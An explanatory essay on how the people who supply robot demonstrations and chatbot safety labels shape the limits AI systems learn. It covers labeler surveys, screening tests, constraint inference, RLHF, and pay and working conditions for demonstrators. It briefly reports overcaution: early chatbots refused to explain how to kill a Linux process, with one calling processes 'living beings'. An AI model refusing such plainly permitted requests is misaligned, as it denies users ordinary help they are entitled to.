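# Who supplies demonstrations and safety labels, and how their makeup shapes the limits AI systems learn

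## How people's behavior and judgments become limits on an AI system

AI systems learn many of their limits from people. Workers steer robots through household chores or film themselves doing them, and a robot trained on the recordings learns what the workers avoided as well as what they did. Other workers label a chatbot's answers safe or unsafe, and developers use the labels to train the chatbot to decline some requests. These workers are rarely representative of the people who will live with the robot or use the chatbot. If those people would have behaved or judged differently, the systems may learn the workers' limits instead of theirs.

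A household robot could learn never to enter a bedroom even if no engineer wrote that rule. This could happen if the people who recorded its thousands of training examples tidied kitchens and hallways in shared flats but stayed out of their housemates' bedrooms. The limit would suit a shared flat, but not a family that wants the robot to bring water to a grandparent who cannot get out of bed. That family would have had no part in setting the limit.

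Research robots have learned small limits of this kind. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove a humanoid robot called Pepper through ten locations on the Penn State campus (bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens). At each one, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions were permissible there. The experimenter typed all the answers, and the resulting table bars image capture in bathrooms, allows it in libraries and kitchens, and allows loud talk only in kitchens. Ayub and Wagner left it to later work to have the robot consult the table before acting. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018), a Baxter robot clearing a workspace tries to throw away a red object, and a user objects that it is hers. The robot then leaves the other red objects alone too, and because of that one objection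 it later refuses a second person's order to throw away something it has classed as the first user's property.

Designers can also write down the desired behavior. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, requires a robot to knock, ask to come in, and pass on its question from the doorway if the person inside tells it not to enter. The imagined robot could hardly have learned this permission-based limit, since none of its recordings shows anyone knocking.

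### Learning limits from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person, called the demonstrator, doing a task directly or through a robot. Teleoperation is steering a robot remotely or through a linked device to make such recordings. Egocentric recording is video from a camera that a person wears at work.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes behavior cloning, in which a system learns to map situations directly to the demonstrator's actions. A robot trained this way has no rule about bedrooms. It stays out because nothing in its training resembles going in. This limit is fragile because small departures from the demonstrated path can compound, and a robot that drifts somewhere the demonstrators never went has no example to follow.

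Other methods try to infer the goals and limits behind people's behavior. A reward is a number that scores how well a system meets its objective, and a constraint is a limit the system must respect while pursuing that objective. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward the demonstrators seem to have been pursuing. Constraint inference usually takes the reward as known and infers which actions the demonstrators treated as forbidden. If a person could have taken a shortcut but did not, a constraint probably ruled it out.

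Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested constraint inference on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked to a goal around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and used walks across the empty floor to learn how people normally move. Their algorithm then looked for the squares that, if forbidden, would best explain the detours. It located the obstacle but also marked as forbidden three squares where nothing stood in the way.

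If no demonstrator enters the bedroom, the method counts that as evidence of a ban only if they had some reason to go there. In a simulated grid, the algorithm missed a real ban on one diagonal move because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made that move anyway. With no check on the number of bans, the best-fitting answer forbids everything that is missing from the recordings, so Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time and stop when another would explain little. Their method can also learn a limit only if every demonstration respects it, so it can't learn a blanket ban on entering bedrooms if even one worker in a thousand walks into one. Liu and colleagues distinguish such hard constraints from soft ones, which tolerate some violations as long as the average stays under a threshold.

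Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" both for what is prohibited and for what is infeasible, so a car that never exceeds a speed limit and a car with a weak engine can lead to the same kind of finding. Similarly, a system would learn the same limit from demonstrators who stayed out of bedrooms because the recording rig would not fit through the door as from demonstrators who stayed out to be polite.

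### Learning limits from safety labels

A safety label is a person's judgment of whether an output or action is safe, or of how harmful it is. The person who gives the label is a labeler, also called an annotator or rater. Developers use these labels in several ways.

People's judgments become limits most directly through a classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that chat applications place these classifiers around the main model to intercept prompts and answers. A classifier can therefore enforce a limit that the main model has not learned.

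*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a cost model to bring the limit into training. Crowdworkers marked a question and its answer as safe only if the pair posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each of these judgments is called a preference comparison. The two rankings can conflict. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A well-organized answer that complies should rank as more helpful, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks should rank as safer.

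The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safe-or-unsafe marks train the cost model, which scores how far an answer violates the constraint, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The labelers' marks determine where that boundary falls. Dai and colleagues then tuned a chatbot to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. They settled for limiting the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe, so a single answer can still violate the constraint. Later methods keep the two scores but apply them at a different stage. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot produces its answer.

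Much preference training has no separate cost model. Lambert describes the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. If labelers keep preferring refusals for a certain kind of question, the model becomes more likely to refuse such questions, even without a stated rule. DPO can also include an explicit safety limit, as in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

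A strange refusal from a chatbot does not by itself show that labelers caused it, still less that a different group of labelers would have prevented it. Around the release of Meta's Llama 2 chat models in 2023, people often tested chatbots by asking how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Lambert reproduces an answer in which the chatbot declines to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Such refusals have since become less common. Lambert also warns against blaming the training method alone. The developers' guidelines for their data determined the balance between safety and usefulness, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives in deployment, played a part too. Language models now supply some preference data, though by Lambert's account the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

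### Skew and the things it resembles

The pool is the demonstrators or labelers whose data a system learns from. The target population is the people whose norms the learned limit should reflect, and choosing it is a decision in its own right. Skew is the difference between a group's share of the pool and its share of the target population. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which half the people are quick to see a post as offensive and half are slow to. The slow half supplies two thirds of the labels, a skew of about 17 percentage points.

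Survey researchers distinguish measurement errors, which arise in defining and recording what one wants to know, from representation errors, which arise in generalizing from the people who answered to the population (*TED-On*, 2019). Skew in who supplies demonstrations and labels is a representation error. *balance* (2023), which describes software for correcting biased samples, traces such errors to coverage and non-response, among other sources. A labeling platform that does not operate in a country has a coverage problem, while pay that only some people will accept leads to something closer to non-response.

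Random labeling errors, such as a tired labeler clicking the wrong button, average out as more labels are collected, provided they fall equally in both directions. But if the pool of labelers is skewed, more labels only give a more precise measure of that pool's opinion.

Disagreement within a group is harder to distinguish from skew in the pool's makeup, but an experiment with a cooking game shows why the distinction matters. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), 300 US adults made onion soup against the clock beside another chef whose onions were farther away. Players could pass onions to the other chef, but doing so lowered their own score. In the first round, the 110 participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. Agents that learned a reward from each group's play took on that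 group's average tendency, so a group difference can pass through demonstrations into a trained system. But the standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21, each more than twice the gap between the averages. In the study's preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in sharing. A pool that matched the country on all four traits would still contain nearly all of that variation. Lambert lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions.

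Bias can also come from the prompts or scenes, because people can judge only what they are shown. Pepper picked its questions at random and never asked whether it could capture images in a classroom or an office, so even a representative crowd would have left the same gaps. Dai and colleagues took most of their first prompts from existing safety datasets, and researchers added their own attacks in later rounds. These choices determined what the crowdworkers could judge. With text, an experimenter can separate the effect of the people from the effect of the prompts by giving different groups identical prompts and comparing their answers. This is harder with demonstrations, because people who film their own chores also film their own homes. Recruiting older demonstrators would change the rooms, the furniture and the chores along with the people.

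### Four premises

The worry about who trains these systems is an argument with separate parts:

1. The pools differ in makeup from the people whom the systems serve.
2. The groups concerned differ in what they do or in what they call unsafe.
3. The difference survives the instructions given to workers, the averaging of their answers, and training.
4. Reweighting the pool, or recruiting a different one, can remove it.

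Any of these can fail while the others hold. A pool of labelers may match the public on every trait that affects the limit, even if it differs in other ways. A pool much younger than the public does no harm if young and old people mark the same answers unsafe. Where labelers do differ, written guidance such as the 14 harm categories may override their personal views, though Lambert treats it as unsettled whether professional labelers follow their instructions or their own values.

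Whether a skew in who supplies the data carries over into the learned limits also depends on the learning method and on what one measures. Averaging people's judgments can hide a minority's view, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method, one demonstrator who crosses a limit can keep the system from learning it, even if everyone else respects it. Eckman and colleagues found that models trained on skewed pools predicted the yes-or-no label for offensive language about as accurately as models trained on a representative pool, but their predicted probabilities were further from the share of people who would call a given post offensive. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this effect of the skew.

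This remedy does not always work. When Eckman and colleagues duplicated labels from the underrepresented half, they corrected the probabilities for offensive language. For hate speech, which was much rarer in their data, duplication brought no clear gain across the full set of posts, though it showed signs of helping on ambiguous ones. They simulated both types of labeler and built in the difference between them, so their results help show whether the correction can work but provide little evidence of how much real groups differ. Weighting also cannot add the views of people who were absent, and only the experimenter was present when Pepper learned its table.

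The makeup of the pool distorts the limit only if the first three premises are all true. If only the fourth is false, the distortion is real, but a better pool will not fix it. Developers would then need another solution, perhaps limits that each household sets for itself, as Baxter's user did when she claimed the red object.

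## Who gives the safety labels

The premise that labelers differ in makeup from the people a chatbot serves should be the easiest of the four to check, since a laboratory can survey its labelers and publish the results. OpenAI did this in 2020 and 2022. The labelers who replied were mostly under 40 and well educated, and most came from two or three countries. But neither group worked mainly on safety, and outsiders know much less about the people who label data for today's chatbots.

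### Two early surveys

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts. They found their labelers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Both teams sent their labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey.

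| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 |
| Largest nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Youngest age groups | 43% aged 20–29, 24% aged 30–39 | 26% aged 18–24, 47% aged 25–34 |
| Oldest age groups | 10% aged 50–59, none 60 or over | 5% aged 55–64, none 65 or over |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | about 85% | 89% |
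| Women | 62% | 44% |

These percentages represent very few people. The InstructGPT nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About half of the 40 contractors did not reply. Fourteen of the 19 who did were under 35, so the share of under-35s among all 40 could be anywhere from 35% to 88%, depending on the ages of the rest.

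The ethnicity figures are even harder to interpret. Ten of the 19 InstructGPT respondents (53%) identified as Southeast Asian, but the Philippines is the only Southeast Asian country among the nationalities. The published categories include East Asian and Southeast Asian but not South Asian, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably chose the nearest option. Anyone who cites the 53% as evidence that Southeast Asian norms shaped ChatGPT is therefore probably counting some Bangladeshis as Southeast Asian.

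How skewed this pool was depends on the population it is compared with. It was very probably skewed by age and education compared with the general public, since no known member was over 64 and few known members lacked a degree. It is harder to say how skewed it was compared with OpenAI's customers at the time. Those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted it toward the employees' own networks, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the customers did not represent all users of language models.

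These surveys have a more basic limit as evidence about safety. The labelers they describe are the best documented in the field, but they taught models to be useful far more than they taught them what to refuse. The summarization labelers judged how well a summary conveyed a post. The InstructGPT contractors saw some sensitive content, but it appeared in only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and the researchers told them to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when they produced training data. The finished model usually complied with harmful requests.

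### Counting people and counting labels

Counting people can also give a false picture of who gave the labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the workers who helped train an early chatbot at Anthropic. About 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came through Upwork. The rest were based in the US and held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

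The select workers were split about evenly between Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but in a typical week the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons, or about four to six times as many per person on average. They chose to take on more tasks, and because they were paid per task, they had a reason to keep conversations short. If every comparison counts equally in training, the preferences of those 15 or so people dominate, which would not be visible in a demographic table that counts each worker once.

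Another group of Mechanical Turk workers, who worked less regularly, mainly did red teaming, which means trying to provoke a system into bad behavior. Their instructions were to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. Because most of their work tested the limits that safety training is supposed to teach, describing only the select workers would leave out people who greatly influence the limits the system learns.

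Anthropic surveyed both groups anonymously, as OpenAI had done with its own labelers. Anonymity lets workers answer without fearing for their jobs, but it also prevents anyone from matching a respondent's age or nationality to that person's labels. These surveys therefore cannot show whether older labelers called more answers harmful, or whether Filipino and American labelers differed on what counts as harmful. A few research datasets do record both the judgment and who made it.

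One product can also draw on several groups of workers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a January 2023 Time magazine article, which reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. No respondent to the InstructGPT survey gave Kenyan as a nationality. The two accounts can both be accurate, since they concern different work, but the survey doesn't cover everyone behind ChatGPT and omits people whose work bore directly on safety. Pay also differed widely between companies. Anthropic tried to pay all its workers well above California's minimum wage, and the same wage will attract different people in Nairobi than in California.

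Users form another pool. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reports that people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback on its models' answers by January 2024, and describes this as a significant gain in diversity. It may be, but the number of countries where people can give feedback does not show how many people do, or how much of the training data comes from each country. Users who rate answers also select themselves, much like respondents to a voluntary survey.

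### How OpenAI screened its applicants

OpenAI's researchers influenced the InstructGPT pool before anyone in it produced a training label. They wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers, so they put applicants through four tests:

1. The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers as sensitive if they could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance by being toxic, sexual, violent or political. Applicants marked the same set, and the researchers measured how often the applicants agreed with them.
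2. Applicants ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality. The researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Applicants wrote answers to a small set of delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Applicants stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

Ouyang and colleagues set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the marking and ranking tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the writing. The last criterion was whether applicants said they knew what would offend particular groups. It had no objective score, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively, working from anonymized results. They used this criterion instead of recruiting by background because they could not legally hire contractors on demographic grounds. The people they chose did not have to belong to the groups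 they claimed to understand.

Two of the four tests rewarded agreement with the laboratory's staff. Applicants lost points for seeing nothing sensitive in a political joke that the researchers had flagged, whether they had been careless or sincerely disagreed. But because the cutoff was 75%, someone who disagreed with the researchers about every political item could still pass if they agreed about everything else and political items made up no more than a quarter of the test. The screening probably removed people who misunderstood the task or disagreed with the researchers across the board more reliably than it removed people with one unusual conviction.

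The summarization project had used a similar filter. Stiennon and colleagues kept applicants who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, then dismissed the weakest performers as the work went on. On one subset of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out data from workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model, so at least for summaries, those workers' labels were more than noise.

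Whether such screening is a fault depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes the roles of extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, labelers apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. Under evidence, they supply information the designers lack. Under authority, their judgment counts because they are entitled to a say, for example as representatives of the public. Agreement with the researchers is a sensible hiring test for extension but makes little sense for authority, because it excludes people for holding the views they were meant to represent.

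OpenAI's early projects mostly fit extension, in which labelers apply the researchers' judgment for them. Stiennon and colleagues define a good summary by their own judgment and explain that, because their time is limited, "we hire labelers to do the comparisons for us". On this view, the most important gap is between the researchers and the public, and recruiting more varied contractors would do little to close it while the researchers' answers remained the standard.

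Ouyang and colleagues also partly checked the effects of screening. They brought in a second set of labelers from the same companies, gave them no screening test and used none of their work for training. These labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, about as often as the screened labelers did, so the model had evidently not learned tastes peculiar to the screened group. But the labelers were judging which answer was better overall. Violent content, harmful advice and similar problems were too rare in the customers' prompts for the researchers to find statistically significant differences between models. And because both groups came through the same companies, the comparison could not reveal any skew from the companies' own recruitment.

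Anthropic did not use this kind of filter. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review one another's conversations but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality, partly because choosing between two answers is harder when the subject is difficult. Workers who often raised difficult subjects therefore tended to get lower agreement scores, and a strict cutoff would have penalized some of the people producing the most useful data on contested questions.

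### What the instructions settle

After hiring labelers, a laboratory influences their labels mainly through its instructions. For InstructGPT, researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when ranking training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders without any change in personal values, so the instructions mattered more in this case than anything a demographic survey would record.

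The wording of the questions also affects how much labelers decide. Early in the project, labelers judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained sexual content or denigrated a protected class. The researchers, rather than the labelers, now chose which kinds of harm counted. Dai and colleagues did something similar with their 14 harm categories.

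Labeling instructions always left some room for judgment. To save money, OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, and labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so for many pairs of answers the recorded preference depended on who received the task. Anthropic gave looser instructions, telling workers that the assistant should never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior" and should politely refuse "highly inappropriate" requests. Each worker had to decide what counted as obviously bad or highly inappropriate. Bai and colleagues write that they largely remained agnostic about which values define acceptable behavior, which in practice left much of that decision to a few dozen crowdworkers.

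Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of its labelers, but also to those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and of the customers, whose prompts determined what the labelers judged. The labelers could not see the setting in which a customer would use an answer, so even a labeler from the customer's own community might have misjudged what the customer needed.

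### Specialists, written policies and AI labelers

The labor market has since become more varied. Slides from a short course at the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) list four sources of labels for AI training data. Crowdworkers from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific are fast and cheap but vary in quality. Doctors, lawyers, linguists and other experts handle specialized tasks at a higher price. Researchers and graduate students label small academic datasets, and language models such as GPT-4 and Claude now label data too. The slides list representative pools as Prolific's selling point, so a developer that wants labels from a cross-section of a population can buy something close to that.

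According to the same slides, labelers usually get a PDF of instructions and start immediately, with no feedback or chance to ask questions, and quality is checked only after the data arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic had talked with their early labelers in chat rooms, where workers could question a rule or bring up a case it did not cover. Workers who have only the PDF must settle those cases from its wording, and whoever wrote it never hears which rules they found wrong.

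A developer can also have a language model read the policy and apply it. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a trial at Google on user reports of content that might violate any of more than 20 policies. About 90% of such reports are mistaken, which wastes human raters' time. For 30 days, the researchers sent a random sample of 2,700 English-language items through both a language model and the usual human review. They estimated that the model could cut the human workload by 41.5% while catching about 95% of the violations.

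People would still make the final decision on everything the model passed along, but they would never see the rest, including the one violation in 20 that the model missed. If those misses were concentrated in, say, insults that only one community recognizes, a more diverse team of human raters would not help, because the insults would never reach them. The trial tested moderation of users' content, not chatbot training, but a developer can divide the work of producing safety labels in the same way.

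Chatbot training has also moved toward relying less on human labelers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys how language model developers set values and gather data, and describes two methods that reduce the need for these workers. With AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of a crowdworker. With deliberative alignment, developers use curated synthetic examples to teach a chatbot to reason about safety, so people don't need to write out the reasoning themselves.

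Suppose a policy forbids instructions for making weapons, and a user asks how soldiers loaded an eighteenth-century musket. Thirty crowdworkers might split twenty to ten over whether a detailed answer is safe. That split would give some indication of how contested the question is, though a different thirty might split the other way. An AI labeler will probably apply the policy in much the same way each time, so thousands of similar questions will receive the same label. How it applies the policy depends on the wording and any attached examples. The policy writers can change the labels by adding a sentence about historical weapons and having the model relabel everything, without recruiting anyone.

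When an AI labels data by following a written policy, the makeup of the crowd matters less and the makeup of the group that writes the policy matters more. None of the surveys described here covers policy writers. They may be experts in law or public health who consult widely, or a handful of colleagues in one office. Their blind spots apply to every label, while a crowdworker's apply only to the labels that worker gives. Crowdworkers keep some indirect influence because developers have trained many language models on human preferences, and an AI labeler may fall back on those preferences where the policy is vague. Human checkers also have some influence when a developer compares the AI's labels with their verdicts.

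A good argument for this arrangement is that outsiders can read a written policy and object to a particular line, which they cannot do with the unspoken judgments of 40 contractors. But this works only if the developer publishes the version that its labelers or models actually use. Developers also began training on human preferences because nobody could write down good behavior precisely enough. A written policy brings that difficulty back, and a model that consistently applies a badly worded rule will make the same mistake everywhere.

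### What outsiders cannot check

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare preference training with two older practices, survey research and content moderation. In preference training, as in a survey, developers select people, ask them questions and aggregate the answers. Like content moderation, preference training determines what a system may produce. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward, focusing on how the company selects and instructs its raters. They find that current practice falls short of survey research standards in several respects, including how it defines the population and combines the answers. They conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whether deployed systems reflect a plurality of views.

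Their close reading covers only OpenAI, so it cannot show how the laboratories rank. The shortage of information also appears in other research, though. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) notes that OpenAI discloses few details about the people behind its feedback, so it relies on the InstructGPT survey, which had 19 respondents, to describe them.

Academic researchers have also often reported little about their labelers. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) recounts an earlier audit of machine-learning papers that used Twitter data. Among those that introduced a new human-labeled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labelers were, 55% said how many there were, and none reported what crowdworkers earned. Even formal transparency measures can require little disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) awarded developers a point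 for naming the organization that employs their data workers, even if they revealed nothing else about the employment.

Companies have reasons to keep their data secret. Some preference data comes from users, and releasing it could violate their privacy. In 2022, Bai and colleagues considered this argument and proposed separating safety data from commercial data so that laboratories could share the safety data openly. They planned to release their own. The commercial rivalry that Lambert describes is harder to overcome.

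Outsiders usually cannot find out how many people labeled the safety data for a current commercial chatbot, where they live, what share of the labels each group supplied, or how much of the work a language model did. They also generally cannot learn how closely applicants had to agree with staff or who wrote the policy that everyone followed. These pools probably differ from the public, because the few that researchers have described do, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much or in which direction. The simplest correction would be to reweight labels from underrepresented groups, but that requires knowing which labels came from those groups, and even the surveys that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out did not record this.

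## Who gives the demonstrations

Outsiders know even less about the people who give demonstrations. Several well-known robot datasets came with no equivalent of OpenAI's survey of 19 contractors. Most public information about paid demonstrators comes from job listings and from journalists who interviewed a few workers each. These sources still give a fair idea of who can get the work and where they do it. They also show that clients closely script many of the recordings, which limits how much of a worker's own behavior a robot can learn.

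### Laboratory staff and students

For *Multiple Interactions Made Easy (MIME)*, Sharma, Mohan and colleagues (2018) collected 8,260 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks, such as pouring, stacking and wiping. The demonstrators did each task both with their own hands and by guiding the arms of a Baxter robot. The researchers used several people partly so that one person's quirks would not bias the data, but they do not report how many people took part or their demographics.

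A platform called RoboTurk let people give demonstrations remotely, by moving a smartphone to steer a robot arm while watching a video stream in a web browser. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *RoboTurk*, used it to gather 137.5 hours of data from remote workers steering simulated robots. Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, then collected 111 hours in a week from 54 people steering three real arms. In principle, anyone with a phone and an internet connection could have joined, so this pool could have been much more varied than a laboratory's. But the researchers' account of the data collection covers only the participants' training and that they all worked remotely, not their ages, genders or countries.

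Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, took the robots out of the laboratory instead. Over a year, 50 people at 13 institutions wheeled robot arms into 52 buildings and recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations. The researchers describe these collectors as working in North America, Asia and Europe, and list them by name. All 50 are authors on the paper. Judging by their affiliations, two worked at KAIST in South Korea, one at the University of Edinburgh, and the rest at institutions in the United States or Canada. The buildings and rooms are unusually varied, but most of the people who gave the demonstrations were robotics researchers at North American institutions.

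Each DROID demonstration comes with the building's name, the type of room and the collector's ID, but no demographic information. Anyone can use the published data to count how many demonstrations each person gave and check whether a few prolific collectors dominate, as a few Mechanical Turk workers did at Anthropic, but not to check whether older and younger collectors behaved differently. OpenAI and Anthropic surveyed their labelers about their backgrounds but could not link the answers to labels.

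Small user studies sometimes record more. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people aged 24 to 40 teach a robot arm three tasks in Prague. The participants moved the arm by hand, steered it with a joystick and controlled it with hand gestures. Seven had never used gestures to steer a robot, and five had never guided an arm by hand. (Whether novices and experts teach robots different things is a separate question from their age or nationality.)

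The study had no participants over 40, so it can't show how a 75-year-old would teach the robot, but it shows how equipment can exclude people. All the participants found guiding the arm by hand the easiest method, though it requires enough strength and mobility to move the arm. The joystick took less physical effort, but wrapping a cable with it took 65 seconds on average, compared with 24 seconds by hand. Someone who couldn't push the arm could still have contributed with the joystick if the researchers accepted slower demonstrations.

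Reviews of human-robot interaction research point to similar gaps, although most people in these studies meet robots rather than train them. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) covers 827 studies presented at the field's leading conference between 2006 and 2022. Participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and researchers gave limited information about their race, disabilities, body type and other traits. The skew varies across studies. In the healthcare studies covered by *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020), 57% of participants were women and the average age was 47, so researchers can evidently recruit older people when they expect them to use the robot. But 55% of these studies did not name the participants' country or region.

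### Operators hired to move like robots

Companies that build humanoid robots also pay people to demonstrate movements. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* that Tesla wanted "data collection operators" for its Optimus robot. Applicants had to be between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall and able to walk for more than seven hours a day. Pay ranged from $25.25 to $48 an hour.

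Tesla's job advertisements confirm that it sets height limits, though the limits vary. A listing on EV Careers, a job site, gives a range of 5 feet 6 inches to 6 feet. Tesla's *Data Collection Operator, Optimus* gives a range of 5 feet 7 inches to 6 feet, while another Tesla listing has a maximum of 6 feet 3 inches. Tesla says the limits are due to the motion-capture equipment.

The average American woman is about 5 feet 4 inches tall, so even the lowest of these minimums rules out most women. Raising the maximum mainly admits more tall men. Tesla also requires operators to carry up to 30 pounds while walking, which excludes many older and disabled people. The listings show who can apply, not whom Tesla has hired, but a pool recruited under these rules will very probably have a smaller share of women and older people than the public does.

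Whether this skew matters depends partly on what the robot is for. Tesla first aimed to automate work in its own factories, so its operators should be compared with factory workers rather than with everyone who might one day own a robot. Height could matter more in a home. A tall operator might reach over a seated person to take a pan from a shelf, while a shorter one would have to walk around, and a robot trained on the tall operator's movements might learn to reach over people.

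Operators also have little room to show how they would behave on their own. Tesla asks them to walk predetermined routes, follow test protocols and carry out precise instructions. In a company video that Rogelberg describes, workers slowly mimed lifting and placing objects while Optimus robots beside them made the same movements with real objects. Workers who mime a lift don't have to protect a fragile object or avoid someone's belongings.

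In China, local governments have reportedly set up dozens of robot training centers. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes one center run by a Shanghai startup, where hundreds of young workers wear virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons. Sixth Tone's *Inside China’s Robot Training Factory* describes "young operators" steering robots in a 4,000-square-meter facility in Shanghai. Both articles describe the workers as young, but these are journalists' impressions, not counts of workers by age.

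The Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website, describes a robot training center in Hubei province with more than 20 simulated settings, including hospitals, kitchens and supermarkets. One trainer there gets only about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials. A robot can learn to deliver a tray in a simulated hospital, but unless someone plays the patient, nobody will object when it comes too close.

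### Filming chores in India and China

Egocentric recording needs no robot, so many more people can do it. In AFP's *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States, pays her 250 rupees, or just over $2, per hour of video. One of its subcontractors has 2,000 contributors.

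Reporters interviewed workers in India, including a 21-year-old engineering graduate and a 55-year-old garland maker. That range is wider than in the Prague study, but reporters choose whom to interview, so these examples cannot show the makeup of the pool. A few workers may also supply a large share of the recordings. The engineering graduate, Rani N., films herself folding towels in an Objectways studio and makes about 90 four-minute videos a day. At that rate, she would need 92 working days to match the 8,260 demonstrations in MIME.

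Some people who appear in these recordings never agreed to train a robot. NPR reporters visited a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*. Shoba Kirubakaran was packing aprons there with a GoPro camera on her head. She had worn one twice before but didn't know the footage would train robots until the reporters told her. She earns $90 a month for a six-day week, or roughly 40 cents an hour. Kannagi Periyasaamy, who also packs aprons there, knows what the recordings are for and is one of the few paid about $2.60 an hour to make them.

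Consent affects who gives demonstrations as well as the workers' rights. If people can refuse, those who dislike being on camera will drop out. A factory that makes everyone on a shift wear a camera records those people too, so its demonstrators may better represent the whole workforce. But their behavior may be less typical, because people who think their employer is watching may follow the rules more closely than usual. Many of the factory workers in DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) fear surveillance.

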